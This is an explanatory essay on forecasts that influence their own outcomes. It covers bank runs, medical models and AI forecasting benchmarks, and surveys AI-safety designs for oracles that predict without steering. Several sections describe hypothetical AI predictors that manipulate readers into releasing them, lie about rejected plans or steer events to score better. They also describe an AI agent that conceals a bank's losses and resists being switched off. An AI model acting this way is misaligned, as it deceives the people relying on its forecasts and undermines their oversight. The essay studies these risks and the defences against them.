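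The remedy works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the policy, and if nothing else influences both the policy and the outcome. Boeken and colleagues call the target "forecast-invariant" if the forecast makes no difference to what happens once the policy is fixed. They proved that someone who knows only which things influence which can be sure a correct conditional forecast exists only when those causal links guarantee forecast-invariance. In the Covid example, the target isn't forecast-invariant if people who read "100% without social distancing" stay at home before the government has decided anything.

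Publishing a forecast about a bank's failure can easily make the forecast wrong. If a system publishes a 20% chance of failure without an emergency loan and a 4% chance with one, depositors may withdraw their money before the central bank decides whether to lend, and both figures will then be too low. If only the central bank sees the figures, depositors can react to the loan but not to the forecast, so the figures can stay accurate. However, outsiders then cannot check them.

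Forecasters can sometimes avoid the problem by looking less far ahead. Boeken and colleagues mention a Covid forecasting project that used horizons too short for new public health measures to have much effect on the figures. But a forecast for next week gives a government little time to prepare.

### Getting an honest answer

A correct conditional forecast may exist without the forecaster having any reason to give it. Suppose a central bank is choosing between two plans to rescue a bank. Plan A has a 50% chance of saving it, and plan B has a 25% chance. The central bank will adopt whichever plan has the higher forecast and pay the forecaster according to the Brier score for that plan.

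If the forecaster reports both figures honestly, the central bank adopts plan A, which has an even chance of success, so the expected score is 0.25. If the forecaster instead puts plan A's chance at 20%, the bank adopts plan B. The 25% forecast for plan B is correct, and its expected score is 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25², or about 0.19. So the forecaster does better by lying, and the bank is now 75% likely to fail. Nobody can catch the lie by checking the outcome, because the lie was about the plan the bank did not try. The figures come from an example that Boeken and colleagues adapted from earlier work. They also describe a traffic forecaster who falsely predicts a terrible jam on one road so that drivers take another whose traffic is easier to predict.

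They proved that ordinary scoring rules cannot in general solve this problem, even when correct conditional forecasts exist. In some cases a forecaster can gain by misreporting the chances of an outcome under the chosen policy as well as under the rejected one.

One proposed remedy is to pay the forecaster mainly for the result. If the central bank pays 1 when the bank survives and 0 when it fails, the expected payment is 0.5 for honest forecasts and 0.25 for the lie. This payment rewards the forecaster for getting the better plan chosen but not for reporting exact probabilities, so the central bank can add a bonus for accuracy. The bonus has to be smaller than the difference in expected payment between the plans, here 0.25, or the forecaster might again prefer the plan that is easier to predict over the better one. The central bank therefore needs a rough estimate of that difference before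 it asks for forecasts. The scheme also gives the forecaster an interest in what happens, which some designers of AI predictors want to avoid.

The other remedy is to score only the forecaster's error. The Brier score also includes the randomness left in the event, which a forecaster can reduce by causing a bank run or steering a decision. With enough outcomes, the central bank can estimate that randomness and subtract it. In the earlier example, forecasts of 10%, 48% and 95% would then all have an expected score of zero, so the forecaster would neither gain nor lose by causing a run. The estimate needs at least two comparable outcomes for each action taken, so it cannot be used for a crisis that happens only once.

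### Calibrated forecasts that say nothing

Grunberg and Modigliani's result requires a reaction function without jumps and a forecaster who knows that function. Perdomo showed in 2025 that a system needs neither if it has many similar cases to learn from. The system publishes a forecast for each case, records the outcome, and adjusts its later forecasts if the earlier ones have run too high or too low. After enough rounds, it picks one of its past forecasting rules at random for each new case. Its forecasts are then close to calibrated, even though people react to them. They can also be calibrated within many separate groups, such as small banks or banks with large bond losses. Quadrupling the number of cases roughly halves the remaining error, and for many kinds of group the computation takes about as long as it would if nobody reacted.

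This is a real answer to Morgenstern. Schools that predict which pupils will drop out, and hospitals that predict which patients will fall ill, have thousands of similar cases every year. But the system learns how people react by publishing forecasts and watching the consequences, some of which may be harmful. This also works only if people keep reacting in the same way. A central bank may see only a few panics in a generation, each under different rules, and that is far too few to learn from.

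Choosing between forecasts at random avoids the problem caused by the jumps. In the Covid example, the system could announce exactly 50% half of the time and slightly more than 50% the other half. After the lower figure, the government would do nothing and many people would fall ill. After the higher figure, it would order social distancing and few people would fall ill. Anyone who read both figures as "50%" would find that many people fell ill half of the time, as the forecasts implied. The system would therefore be calibrated, but its random choice would determine whether the government ordered social distancing.

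Perdomo's own example has the same flaw. Suppose an event is always one percentage point more likely than the forecast if the forecast is 50% or lower, and one point less likely if it is higher, so that no single forecast is correct. A system that switches at random between 50% and slightly more is almost perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts are always about 50%, so they explain none of the variation in outcomes. Its expected squared error is 0.25. If it announced 0% instead, the event would happen 1% of the time and the error would be 0.01. Announcing 100% would give the same error, because the event would happen 99% of the time.

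Perdomo concludes that a good predictor should sometimes steer events and not just match them. But accuracy gives no reason to prefer preventing an event to causing it, because the error is the same either way. When the event is a bank run, the choice between the two is crucial, and someone has to decide which outcome is better on grounds other than accuracy.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the subject, defines the field's terms for these two standards. A model is "stable" if no other model would do better on the data produced by using the first. It is "optimal" if it has the lowest error when each model is tested on the data that its own use would produce. Neither property implies the other. All three self-consistent forecasts for the bank are stable, but only the 95% forecast is optimal. In Perdomo's example, the calibrated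 system is stable but has about the largest error possible.

Stability can also hide harm to individuals. Suppose a lender charges people higher interest if its model predicts a high risk of default, and the higher payments make default more likely. A model trained on such loans may predict defaults very well, partly because its own predictions cause some of them. Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest that the lender could forecast the risk at each interest rate, which is another use of conditional forecasts.

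### An accurate model that harms patients

A medical model can cause harm while its accuracy appears to improve. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025), by van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects and experts advise using less of it, the hospital decides to keep it for the patients likely to live longest. It builds a model that uses a tumour's growth rate to predict whether a patient will survive six months. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But radiotherapy was helping those patients, because fast-growing tumours respond better to it, and the hospital now gives it only to patients it does not help.

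Invented numbers can illustrate what happens to the model's accuracy. Suppose the hospital has equal numbers of patients with slow-growing and fast-growing tumours, and radiotherapy makes no difference to survival in the slow group.

| | Everyone treated | Only the slow group treated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slow-growing tumours: alive after six months | 60% | 60% |
| Fast-growing tumours: alive after six months | 40% | 20% |
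| Discrimination (AUC) | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Doctors often judge such models by discrimination, or how well the models separate patients who survive from those who die. The usual measure, AUC, is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. In the example, AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because using the model has doubled the gap between the groups and caused one more death for every five patients with fast-growing tumours. A hospital that checked only AUC would think the model had improved.

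Van Amsterdam and colleagues also found in numerical experiments that such cases do not require extreme assumptions about the effects of treatment. The reverse can happen too. If a model identifies people at high risk of a heart attack and their doctors give them an effective drug, fewer of them have heart attacks. Their outcomes become more like everyone else's, so the model's discrimination falls, and a hospital might withdraw a model that was saving lives.

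Checking calibration would show that something had changed, but not whether the change was good. The cancer model gave patients with fast-growing tumours a 40% chance of surviving six months, but only 20% did after the new policy. If a heart model gives a group a 30% risk and treatment reduces it to 15%, that forecast is also out by a factor of two, but because treatment helped the patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that if a model is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, then either nobody's treatment changed or the changes made no difference to the outcome, so in their setting a model that stays calibrated is useless for deciding on treatment.

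This is consistent with Perdomo's result, because Perdomo asks only that forecasts be calibrated after people react to them. A forecast can meet that standard even if it would have been wrong had nobody seen it. The medical result covers a simple setting, in which patients differ in one yes-or-no feature and the old policy treated either everyone or no one. Real hospitals are more complicated, but a warning that leads to effective action should still look too pessimistic afterwards.

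### What a good score is evidence for

When a forecast cannot affect the event, or hardly anyone acts on it, accuracy is good evidence that the forecaster understands what is likely to happen. Most tournament questions are of this kind, since few people would act on a ForecastBench entry. AI systems have matched the best human forecasters on such questions. This is evidence of how well they forecast when the reaction function is nearly flat, but much weaker evidence of how well they would forecast if millions of bank depositors acted on their predictions.

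When people act on a forecast, a good score shows only that the forecast matched an outcome it may have helped to cause. The 95% forecast of a bank run and the cancer model would both score well, while a successful warning of an epidemic would score badly. A record of accuracy, good or bad, therefore cannot show whether publishing a forecast did more good than harm, because that depends on what would have happened with a different forecast or with none.

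Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend experiments to find out how using a model changes outcomes. A hospital group can give the model to some randomly chosen clinicians and compare their patients' outcomes with those of other clinicians' patients. A government could similarly test a warning about local floods or crop prices by sending it to some districts first. Nobody can run such an experiment on a nationwide bank panic that spreads in a weekend, so anyone who publishes a forecast of one has to guess at the reaction function.

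## Designs for an AI that predicts without steering

A very capable AI system might accurately predict how depositors would react to its forecast of a bank panic. Its designers would want to be sure that it did not use this prediction to steer the outcome through its choice of forecast. AI safety researchers began studying this problem years before AI systems could forecast well, because many of them hoped to build an oracle, a system that only answers questions.

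If a government gave an AI agent control of a troubled bank's computers and told it to prevent a failure, the agent might freeze withdrawals or conceal losses. It would also have a reason to resist being switched off, since it could not save the bank afterwards. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) cites arguments that almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to protect itself and gain power. An oracle would only estimate the bank's chance of failing and leave the central bank to decide what to do.

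But an oracle can still affect the world through the people who read its answers. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, gets its highest reward for escaping, and has at least one possible answer that would eventually lead people to release it. An oracle that maximises its reward will give that answer, however secure its computer is.

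Another objection applies even if an oracle has no goal of escaping. An oracle rewarded for accuracy does better in a predictable world, and its answers can make the world more predictable. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) mentions the worst case, in which the oracle benefits because dead people are easier to predict than living ones. *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), by the AI safety researcher Abram Demski, explores the worry through a story about a fictional prediction machine. The story prompted a long discussion of how such a machine might come to make self-fulfilling prophecies without being programmed to.

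### Training on past events and on published forecasts

A predictor trained on bank failures between 1990 and 2020 cannot change which of those banks failed, so training does not reward it for influence. But if it then publishes forecasts about today's banks, and developers adjust it every month according to the results, a version whose warnings start bank runs will look unusually accurate. In the earlier bank example, announcing a 95% chance of a run had a better expected Brier score than announcing 10%, so developers who kept the best-scoring version would keep the one that caused runs.

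*Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, a response to Demski's story, points out that a predictor could move towards a self-fulfilling forecast through repeated use alone, without planning to, as happened with the daily corrections in the bank example.

Training only on past events is safer, but Hudson describes how it could still go wrong. One system might report its best estimate, while another gives whichever answer will score best. Both give the same answers about past events, so training cannot distinguish them. Their answers would differ once people acted on the forecasts and the second system could take that into account. Hudson adds that competition between companies could favour predictors that steer, even if no training method rewards steering.

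Current AI forecasters learn mostly from the past, as far as their developers have disclosed. The underlying language models first learn from existing text, and developers who then train them to forecast have generally used questions whose answers were already known, partly because waiting for new events is slow. However, AI companies usually also train these models on people's ratings of their answers, which Bengio and colleagues regard as rewarding a model for its effects on people. Companies that sell forecasts rarely say whether they retrain on the results of forecasts that customers have acted on. A developer who keeps whichever version has the best live record is also selecting on those results. Such training or selection matters little while hardly anyone acts on the forecasts, but it will matter more as the customers become larger.

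### Predicting as if nobody will read the answer

Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed a "counterfactual oracle", which gains no reward from influencing its readers. Suppose a user asks how much profit a company will make next year, and the oracle records an answer. With a small probability, say 1 in 100, a random device hides the answer before anybody sees it. After the year ends, an automatic system compares the hidden answer with the actual profit and rewards the oracle under a proper scoring rule. Otherwise, the oracle gets no reward and shuts down before the user reads the answer.

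If F is the profit, o is the oracle's answer and S is the scoring rule, the reward is

R = I × S(F, o)

where I is 1 if the device hides the answer and 0 if it does not. A hidden answer cannot affect the profit, so the oracle gets the best expected reward by reporting the profit to expect if nobody reads its forecast. An answer that manipulates its readers earns nothing.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this design with a small neural network and 26 fictional companies. Without a public forecast, the companies earned 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. When a forecast was published, each company earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned to predict profits almost perfectly when its forecasts were hidden, but its published forecasts stayed wrong. For a company that would have earned 6, it published a forecast of 6, and the company then earned 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. A published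 forecast of 10.5 would have come true, because the company would then have earned 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5.

Heitzig (2026) objects in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* that such an oracle describes the wrong world, one where nobody has read its forecast. An investor who has read the forecast of 6 does not live in that world, and knew before asking that they wouldn't.

The objection is right about the investor, who wants to know the actual profit. It is weaker for a health official who asks how many people will catch a disease, because the official may want to know what will happen without a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) argues that people who ask about future risks want forecasts that prevent themselves from coming true. But a forecast that assumes nobody will read it still includes whatever people would do without it. If doctors would notice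 the outbreak anyway, the forecast includes their response, so a low figure is no reason to tell them to relax. Separate forecasts for each policy would be more useful.

Training the oracle also takes many questions, because it learns only from hidden answers. If 1 answer in 100 is hidden, it needs about 100,000 questions to get 1,000 training examples, and each example leaves a user without an answer that might have been an urgent warning. The user cannot ask a second oracle instead, because the first might then predict a world in which people had read the second one's answer. If the question is whether a medical treatment will work, doctors have to try the treatment even when the answer is hidden, because otherwise there is no result to score the prediction against.

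*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* avoids losing answers by erasing them only in the system's internal model of the world. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* similarly suggests asking a system to assume that its output has no effect. But the paper warns that if this assumption contradicts what the system has learned, the probability is undefined and any answer could count as correct.

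Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can choose only from a short list of answers that its designers think are safe. That makes it hard for the oracle to persuade anyone to release it, but even a one-number answer may be enough to start a bank run. They advise against asking it questions where naming a possibility makes it likely.

### Setting predictors against each other

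Hudson's method lets people read the forecasts and act on them, but removes the forecaster's reward for influencing their choice. In the earlier example of two rescue plans, a single forecaster gained by understating plan A's 50% chance of success, so that the central bank adopted plan B, which had a 25% chance.

Hudson would ask two predictors and reward each for how much more accurate it is than the other. The central bank takes the higher of the two forecasts for each plan and adopts the plan with the highest forecast. Suppose both predictors put plan A at 20% and plan B at 25%. The central bank adopts plan B, and the predictors tie. If one of them switches to the honest 50% for plan A, the central bank adopts plan A instead. The honest forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.25, while the 20% forecast has 0.5 × 0.8² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.34. The honest predictor wins by 0.09 on average,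 so the shared lie is unstable. Exaggeration fails for the same reason. If both put plan B at 90%, either can win by reporting the honest 25%.

Both predictors forecast the same event, so its randomness adds equally to both Brier scores and cancels in the difference between them. Neither predictor therefore gains from making the event more predictable. Unlike the earlier remedy of scoring only the error, this method needs just one outcome, so it could be used in a one-off crisis.

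Hudson proved that with two or more predictors scored this way, whenever no predictor can gain by changing its forecasts, the central bank adopts the plan it would prefer if it knew the true probabilities. The forecasts for that plan are also honest. Among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only this kind of zero-sum scoring can achieve this, so developers are unlikely to get honest conditional forecasts by accident. The central bank could also use this method to find the best of 1,000 possible plans in about ten comparisons, by repeatedly splitting them into halves. The plans have to be detailed, though, because if a plan were just to "lend", the forecasts could still influence the size of the loan.

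In a simulation with eight actions and eight possible outcomes, Hudson deliberately trained predictors with a reward for steering. Without competition, their forecasts across all the actions improved at first but then became less accurate, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. When predictors competed under zero-sum scoring, both the forecasts and the results kept improving. In predictors that had already learned to steer, competition between two slightly different predictions reduced the steering faster and further than removing the reward for it did. Hudson compares removing the reward to training only on historical data.

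The main weakness of the proofs is that they assume every predictor knows the true probabilities. A predictor that knew more than its rival about plan B would expect to win by more if the central bank adopted plan B, so it might have a reason to steer the bank that way. In Hudson's simulation, predictors with somewhat different information remained honest, but the test was very simple. Forecasts for rejected plans are also less reliable because nobody scores them. The central bank could improve them by sometimes choosing at random between plans it finds acceptable.

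The method addresses only influence over the central bank's choice. If depositors also read the forecasts, two predictors that both forecast a 95% chance of a run may tie, just as they would if both forecast 10%. Competition then does not favor the lower forecast.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Bengio and colleagues want to prevent a predictor from developing goals. Their 2025 proposal for a "Scientist AI" introduced the idea, and *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* gave a formal argument for it in July 2026.

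Bengio and colleagues would start by rewriting the training data, a step they call contextualisation. Suppose a bank's chief executive tells a newspaper that the bank is sound. A language model that learns to continue text may learn to make such statements. The data for their proposed system, the Scientist AI, would record only that the executive made the statement, with the date and the source. "The bank is sound" would be a separate hypothesis, and the system would estimate its probability from how well the hypothesis explained the evidence. Only direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements would count as facts. A user could then ask how likely it is that the bank is sound without getting an imitation of what an executive would say.

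The system would learn the probabilities that follow from a fixed set of data and a broad set of starting assumptions. Its training would have to be "consequence-invariant", meaning that no version of the system may be rewarded or selected for the effects its answers would have. Developers could not choose between two saved versions by checking which one made better forecasts after release. They could include later events in the data for a new training run, but only as ordinary records. The system could still learn to predict the effects of its own forecasts.

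The formal definition uses symmetry. In a simple example, a number starts at 0 and moves up or down by one at each step, and a published forecast can influence the direction. If up and down are equally likely beforehand, a consequence-invariant predictor has to treat the two directions as mirror images. It cannot steer the number towards +5, because it would have to steer equally hard towards −5. But it could still hold the number at 0, which is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap, and also that outsiders would find the property hard to test.

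After training, ordinary computer code around the predictor would decide what to publish. If several forecasts would be correct after people had reacted to them, the code would choose between them by written rules that people could audit, such as preferring the one with the lowest risk of harm. A guardrail would then withhold any forecast for which

log-odds of harm if published − log-odds of harm if withheld ≥ α

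where α is a limit set by the designers. Suppose that the chance of a run on a bank is 10% if the system publishes nothing and 95% if it publishes a forecast of 95%. Publication would raise the odds of a run from 1 to 9 to 19 to 1, or 171 times. A guardrail that blocked any forecast that doubled the odds would easily block this one.

Bengio and colleagues say the guardrail assumes that withholding a forecast is the cautious choice, which would be false for a flood warning. Depositors who knew how the guardrail worked might also treat a refusal to forecast as bad news and withdraw their money anyway.

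The central theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when untrained, randomly generated predictors are grouped by how well they fit the training target. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. The proof is short if we assume C is finite. The hard part is showing that C and R are both small, and nobody can calculate either directly.

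Bengio and colleagues argue that R should be small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In one example, causing such harm requires a mental-health chatbot's guardrail to misjudge 100 exchanges with each of 100 users. If each error independently had a 1% chance, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They say that the theorem does not assume independence, and it would be a bad assumption, because a single blind spot could cause all 10,000 errors. Tests could show that R is too large by finding many dangerous predictors, but could not prove that it is small.

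The paper's own list of what it does not establish is long. The safety argument does not cover:

- harm from honest mistakes due to too little data or computing power;
- people who misuse honest forecasts, or attack the system with malicious questions;
- data or starting assumptions that someone has designed to steer the system's answers;
- whether the data contain enough information to recognise the relevant dangers;
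- AI agents built on top of the predictor, or several predictors that interact.

It also only partly solves the problem of finding out what a network "knows" but does not express in words.

Even if all of this worked, somebody would still have to define harm. Suppose a bank is insolvent, and each week it stays open adds to the losses that taxpayers will have to cover. A run would hurt some depositors but might save public money. The Scientist AI could estimate both effects, but its designers would have to decide which of them the guardrail should count. The proposal moves that choice from a network's hidden goals to written rules, which improves accountability, but only if outsiders can read and challenge them.

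### Answering with a range

Heitzig lets forecasts influence people, since that is why people consult an oracle, but aims to leave the oracle no choice about the direction of that influence. Suppose a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will also read the answer. If the oracle announces 10%, they lose heart and the chance becomes 10%. If it announces 90%, they put in more money and effort and the chance becomes 90%. A forecast of 80% would also be correct, but announcing a slightly higher or lower figure would move the actual chance even further from 80%. The oracle has no basis in the question for choosing among the three correct forecasts.

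Heitzig would therefore have the oracle report a set of probabilities. The set must contain exactly the probabilities that could result from readers acting on any part of it, because readers may focus on one part of the answer. A weaker rule would require only that the true chance lie within the set once the oracle has announced it. The oracle could always meet that rule by answering "0% to 100%", which would give the founder no information.

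The oracle builds the smallest such set by starting with what would happen if it refused to answer. In Heitzig's example, the startup would then have a 40% chance, so 40% goes into the set. Announcing 40% would lower the chance to about 31%, so 31% goes in too. Repeating this step adds 23%, 17%, 14% and eventually 10%. If the oracle has to report an unbroken range, and a range never provokes a more extreme reaction than the single figures in it, the answer is 10% to 40%. This range excludes the forecasts of 80% and 90% because the process starts below 80% and never crosses it. If the startup had an 85% chance without any forecast, the answer would be 85% to 90%.

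The Knaster-Tarski theorem guarantees that a smallest set exists, even when no single forecast is correct. In the earlier Covid example, the set would contain only 0% and 100%. That is correct but almost useless to the government, which would learn far more from a separate forecast for each policy.

The oracle no longer has a choice, but its designers still choose the rule it follows. Heitzig also describes a more even-handed rule, which requires the oracle to include every self-consistent forecast and gives the founder a range of 10% to 90%. Investors who would back her after reading "10% to 90%" might not after reading "10% to 40%", so the choice of rule can decide the startup's fate, much as the choice between 10% and 90% did. The advantage is that the designers choose the rule in advance, without knowing whose startup it will affect.

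The answers can also be awkward to report. If wide ranges unsettle the founder, as Heitzig assumes in the full example, the smallest set is a continuous range from 10% to about 26%, plus scattered points up to 40%. The oracle also needs information about how people would react to every possible answer, but it only gets data on their reaction to the one it gives, a problem Heitzig leaves open.

Heitzig suggests using these sets in the Scientist AI, where a fixed rule could replace the designers' rules for choosing between self-consistent forecasts. The guardrail could also use a range for the risk of harm, and refer a forecast to a person when the range is too wide for a clear decision.

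### What the proofs and experiments cover

| Design | Proved | Assumed | Built |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counterfactual oracle | The best-rewarded answer is an honest forecast of what happens if nobody reads it | The oracle cannot tamper with the automatic scoring | A small network that predicts the profits of 26 fictional companies |
| Joint scoring | The decision-maker gets honest forecasts for the best option and chooses it | All predictors know the true probabilities | A simulation with eight actions |
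| Scientist AI | The chance of a dangerous predictor is at most C × R | C and R are small, and developers can meet the training requirements | Nothing yet; the 2026 paper specifies requirements, and gives no finished method for rewriting the data |
| Set-valued answers | A smallest self-consistent set exists, and a computer can approximate it | The oracle can estimate reactions to answers it never gives | A worked numerical example |

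None of these papers tests its design on human readers or real events. Joint scoring would be the easiest design to adopt for a company that wanted to sell a forecaster next year, because the company could score two versions of an existing model against each other. Rewriting a language model's entire training data would be a far larger project.

### Whether an analysis-only system escapes the problem

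An analysis-only system makes no forecasts, so it cannot improve its score by making the future more predictable. But it still chooses which facts its readers see. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe news aggregators, which show people stories that reinforce their views, as very weak manipulative oracles. If developers trained an analysis-only system on user ratings or reading time, they would reward it for its effects on readers, which consequence-invariant training rules out.

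The reasoning behind the low-bandwidth oracle implies that an analysis may be riskier than a forecast, because it has more possible outputs. A forecast in whole percentages has 101 possible values, while a report that selects 10 facts from 50 has about 10 billion possible selections, not counting differences in wording. As the comparison with failed banks showed, two truthful selections can leave depositors with opposite impressions, and no later event will show which was fairer.

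Some of the safeguards would also work for analysis. Rewriting the data and ignoring consequences in training work for both the claim that a bank is sound today and the claim that it will survive the month. The guardrail is harder to apply to analysis because it depends on predicting what readers will do with a report. Designers of an analysis-only system would have to either let it make such predictions privately or publish its reports without checking whether they were likely to start a bank run.

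## How accurate AI forecasts are, and on which questions

*A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024), which introduced ForecastBench, found that the best language models, such as GPT-4 Turbo, roughly matched the median answer of people with little or no forecasting experience and did significantly worse than superforecasters. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, contrasted the election forecaster Nate Silver's guess that AI would take 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters with the economist Tyler Cowen's guess of one or two years. Nine months later, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, reported that AI had probably reached that level.

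ForecastBench contains two kinds of question in equal numbers. A program generates the "dataset" questions from regularly updated records, such as share prices, economic statistics and ACLED, a database of political violence. A typical one asks whether a company's share price will be higher on a certain date than it is now. The "market" questions come from forecasting platforms, including prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability.

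Many AI systems now rank above the superforecasters on dataset questions, where it helps to look up a lot of data and work out base rates. The institute considers market questions a better test of human-like skill, because they often concern one-off events. In July 2026 Cassi AI's system became the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

The lead may be due to chance. The institute tested whether Cassi's system and the superforecasters differed in accuracy on the leaderboard that combines both kinds of question, and got a p-value of 0.41. If the two were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction 41% of the time. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were 0.14 to 0.16. These results don't establish a difference in accuracy between any of these systems and the superforecasters, though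 one may exist.

The comparison is also indirect. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that 39 superforecasters made forecasts only once, on 21 July 2024, and that the AI systems have answered different, later questions. ForecastBench adjusts for each question's difficulty, but the institute warns that the comparison becomes less reliable with time. It announced a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by early December.

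Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the 2024 superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although research shows that teams outperform individuals. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in how they compare with AI. One superforecaster, quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, said that if enough AI systems enter, one will eventually beat a fixed human score by chance. These are good objections to any claim that AI has beaten people at their best, but they matter less to a ministry whose alternative is a single overworked analyst.

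### Contests on the same questions

Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, gives people and AI systems the same new questions, which avoids the problem of relying on old human forecasts. On 1 December, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported that a team of ten professional forecasters had beaten a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. These results are better evidence of rough parity than ForecastBench offers.

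Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. The bots also varied a lot in quality. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, so a buyer shouldn't assume that an untested product forecasts as well as the best ones.

AI systems did better in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to anyone. Hindustan Times reported that they took first, second and fifth places among hundreds of entrants in the contest that ended on 5 September 2026. The questions included whether a hantavirus outbreak would affect at least five people who had not been passengers on the ship MV Hondius, and what the price of Brent crude oil would be. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winning bot, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, and beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

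The cup's human entrants may not be the world's best forecasters. The scoring also rewards staying closest to the right answer for longest, which may favour a bot that can update every forecast every day. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* describes such results as closer to exhibition matches than to strict contests, even though its writer works with Preseen, a competing start-up. The writer thinks speed is AI's main advantage. Preseen's system can do research in half an hour that would take the writer a week, and for one cup question it read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian election board's documents. It still sometimes makes overconfident forecasts, misapplies probability or misses connections that a person would make.

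### Whether the systems copy market prices

ForecastBench gives forecasters the market price for each market question from ten days before their forecasts are due. Good Judgment points out that the forecasts of one model, GPT-4.5, correlated almost perfectly with those prices (0.994). An earlier Good Judgment post noted that ForecastBench's managers have acknowledged that several models copy the prices. A model that copies prices could score well without any ability to forecast.

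To test the charge of copying, Dominus calculated that a forecaster who always submitted the price in the prompt would score 70.9 on the Brier Index, where higher is better.

| Entrant | Brier Index on market questions |
| --- | --- |
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Someone who copies the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
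| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Of the 527 entrants with enough results to test, 442 did significantly worse than the market price, and none did significantly better once Dominus corrected for the number of tests. Without that correction, two seemed to beat the price, about as many as would be expected by luck. But those two were Cassi's system and the superforecasters, which other people had singled out before Dominus ran the analysis, so luck is a less convincing explanation than it would be for two arbitrary entrants.

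The superforecasters also had the market prices. One wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." So copying the prices can't explain why Cassi's system matches the superforecasters, unless it also explains much of their own score.

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) reports a similar test on ForecastBench questions from October and November 2025. The baseline used no AI, only market prices for the market questions and past frequencies for the dataset questions, and scored 69.9 on the Brier Index. Murphy's system scored 73.3, a significant improvement. Cassi's scored 70.8, and neither it nor xAI's system was significantly better than the baseline. Murphy's system gained mostly on the dataset questions, and its advantage over the market price on market questions could have been chance.

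Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test that compared an AI system's forecasts of the US central bank's interest rate decisions with the market's. The AI did only as well as the market, and its written reasoning showed that it relied heavily on market prices. Before the bank cut rates in September 2025, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market stayed in the low 90s and the AI dipped below 90%.

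Trading profits are evidence that AI systems do more than copy market prices, because betting at a copied price gives a trader no advantage. FutureSearch's portfolio on the prediction market Kalshi, initially worth $100,000, grew by 6% between June and September 2026, according to Hindustan Times. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. A gain that large is very unlikely to be luck, even allowing for the many traders whose losses are never reported. But some of the profit may come from reacting to news faster than other traders, which would be little help to a government that wants to know what will happen next year.

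In a crisis, an AI system may have no market price to copy. No prediction market is likely to offer bets on whether a particular mid-sized bank will fail this month. The scores of 51.5 and 68.1 show how much ForecastBench's simple test models depend on market prices. The best systems should cope better without them, because they have search tools and do well on dataset questions, which have no market price. But anyone buying forecasts for a crisis should ask for the system's record on questions where it had no market price.

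### Conditional and long-range questions

A central bank deciding whether to lend needs a forecast for each choice. Astral Codex Ten reported in November 2026 that the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI systems on such conditional questions in about late 2025. The systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions, apparently because they did not fully understand the concept. The institute's researchers expected gradual improvement. They thought the systems were still worse than top superforecasters, but would not guess whether they were better than an average smart person. A new test was due within a few months.

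Companies already sell these forecasts. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* describes one function that forecasts what would follow from an event and another that forecasts what the user's own choice would cause, but their availability is not evidence that either is accurate.

Testing causal forecasts is hard because nobody can rerun history. The institute is trying to work around this with Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game Civilization. Researchers can load a saved game, play it on many times with and without one change, and compare the change's effect with a system's forecast of it. Forecasting a game is much easier than forecasting a country, but the institute hopes that the drop in accuracy from ordinary to causal questions is similar in both.

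Long-range forecasts take a long time to test. The Metaculus Cup covers only about four months. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers a longer period, using 38 questions that 169 people answered in 2022 and that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate. Scott Alexander knows of one study of forecasts over 25 years, but it also tested people rather than AI.

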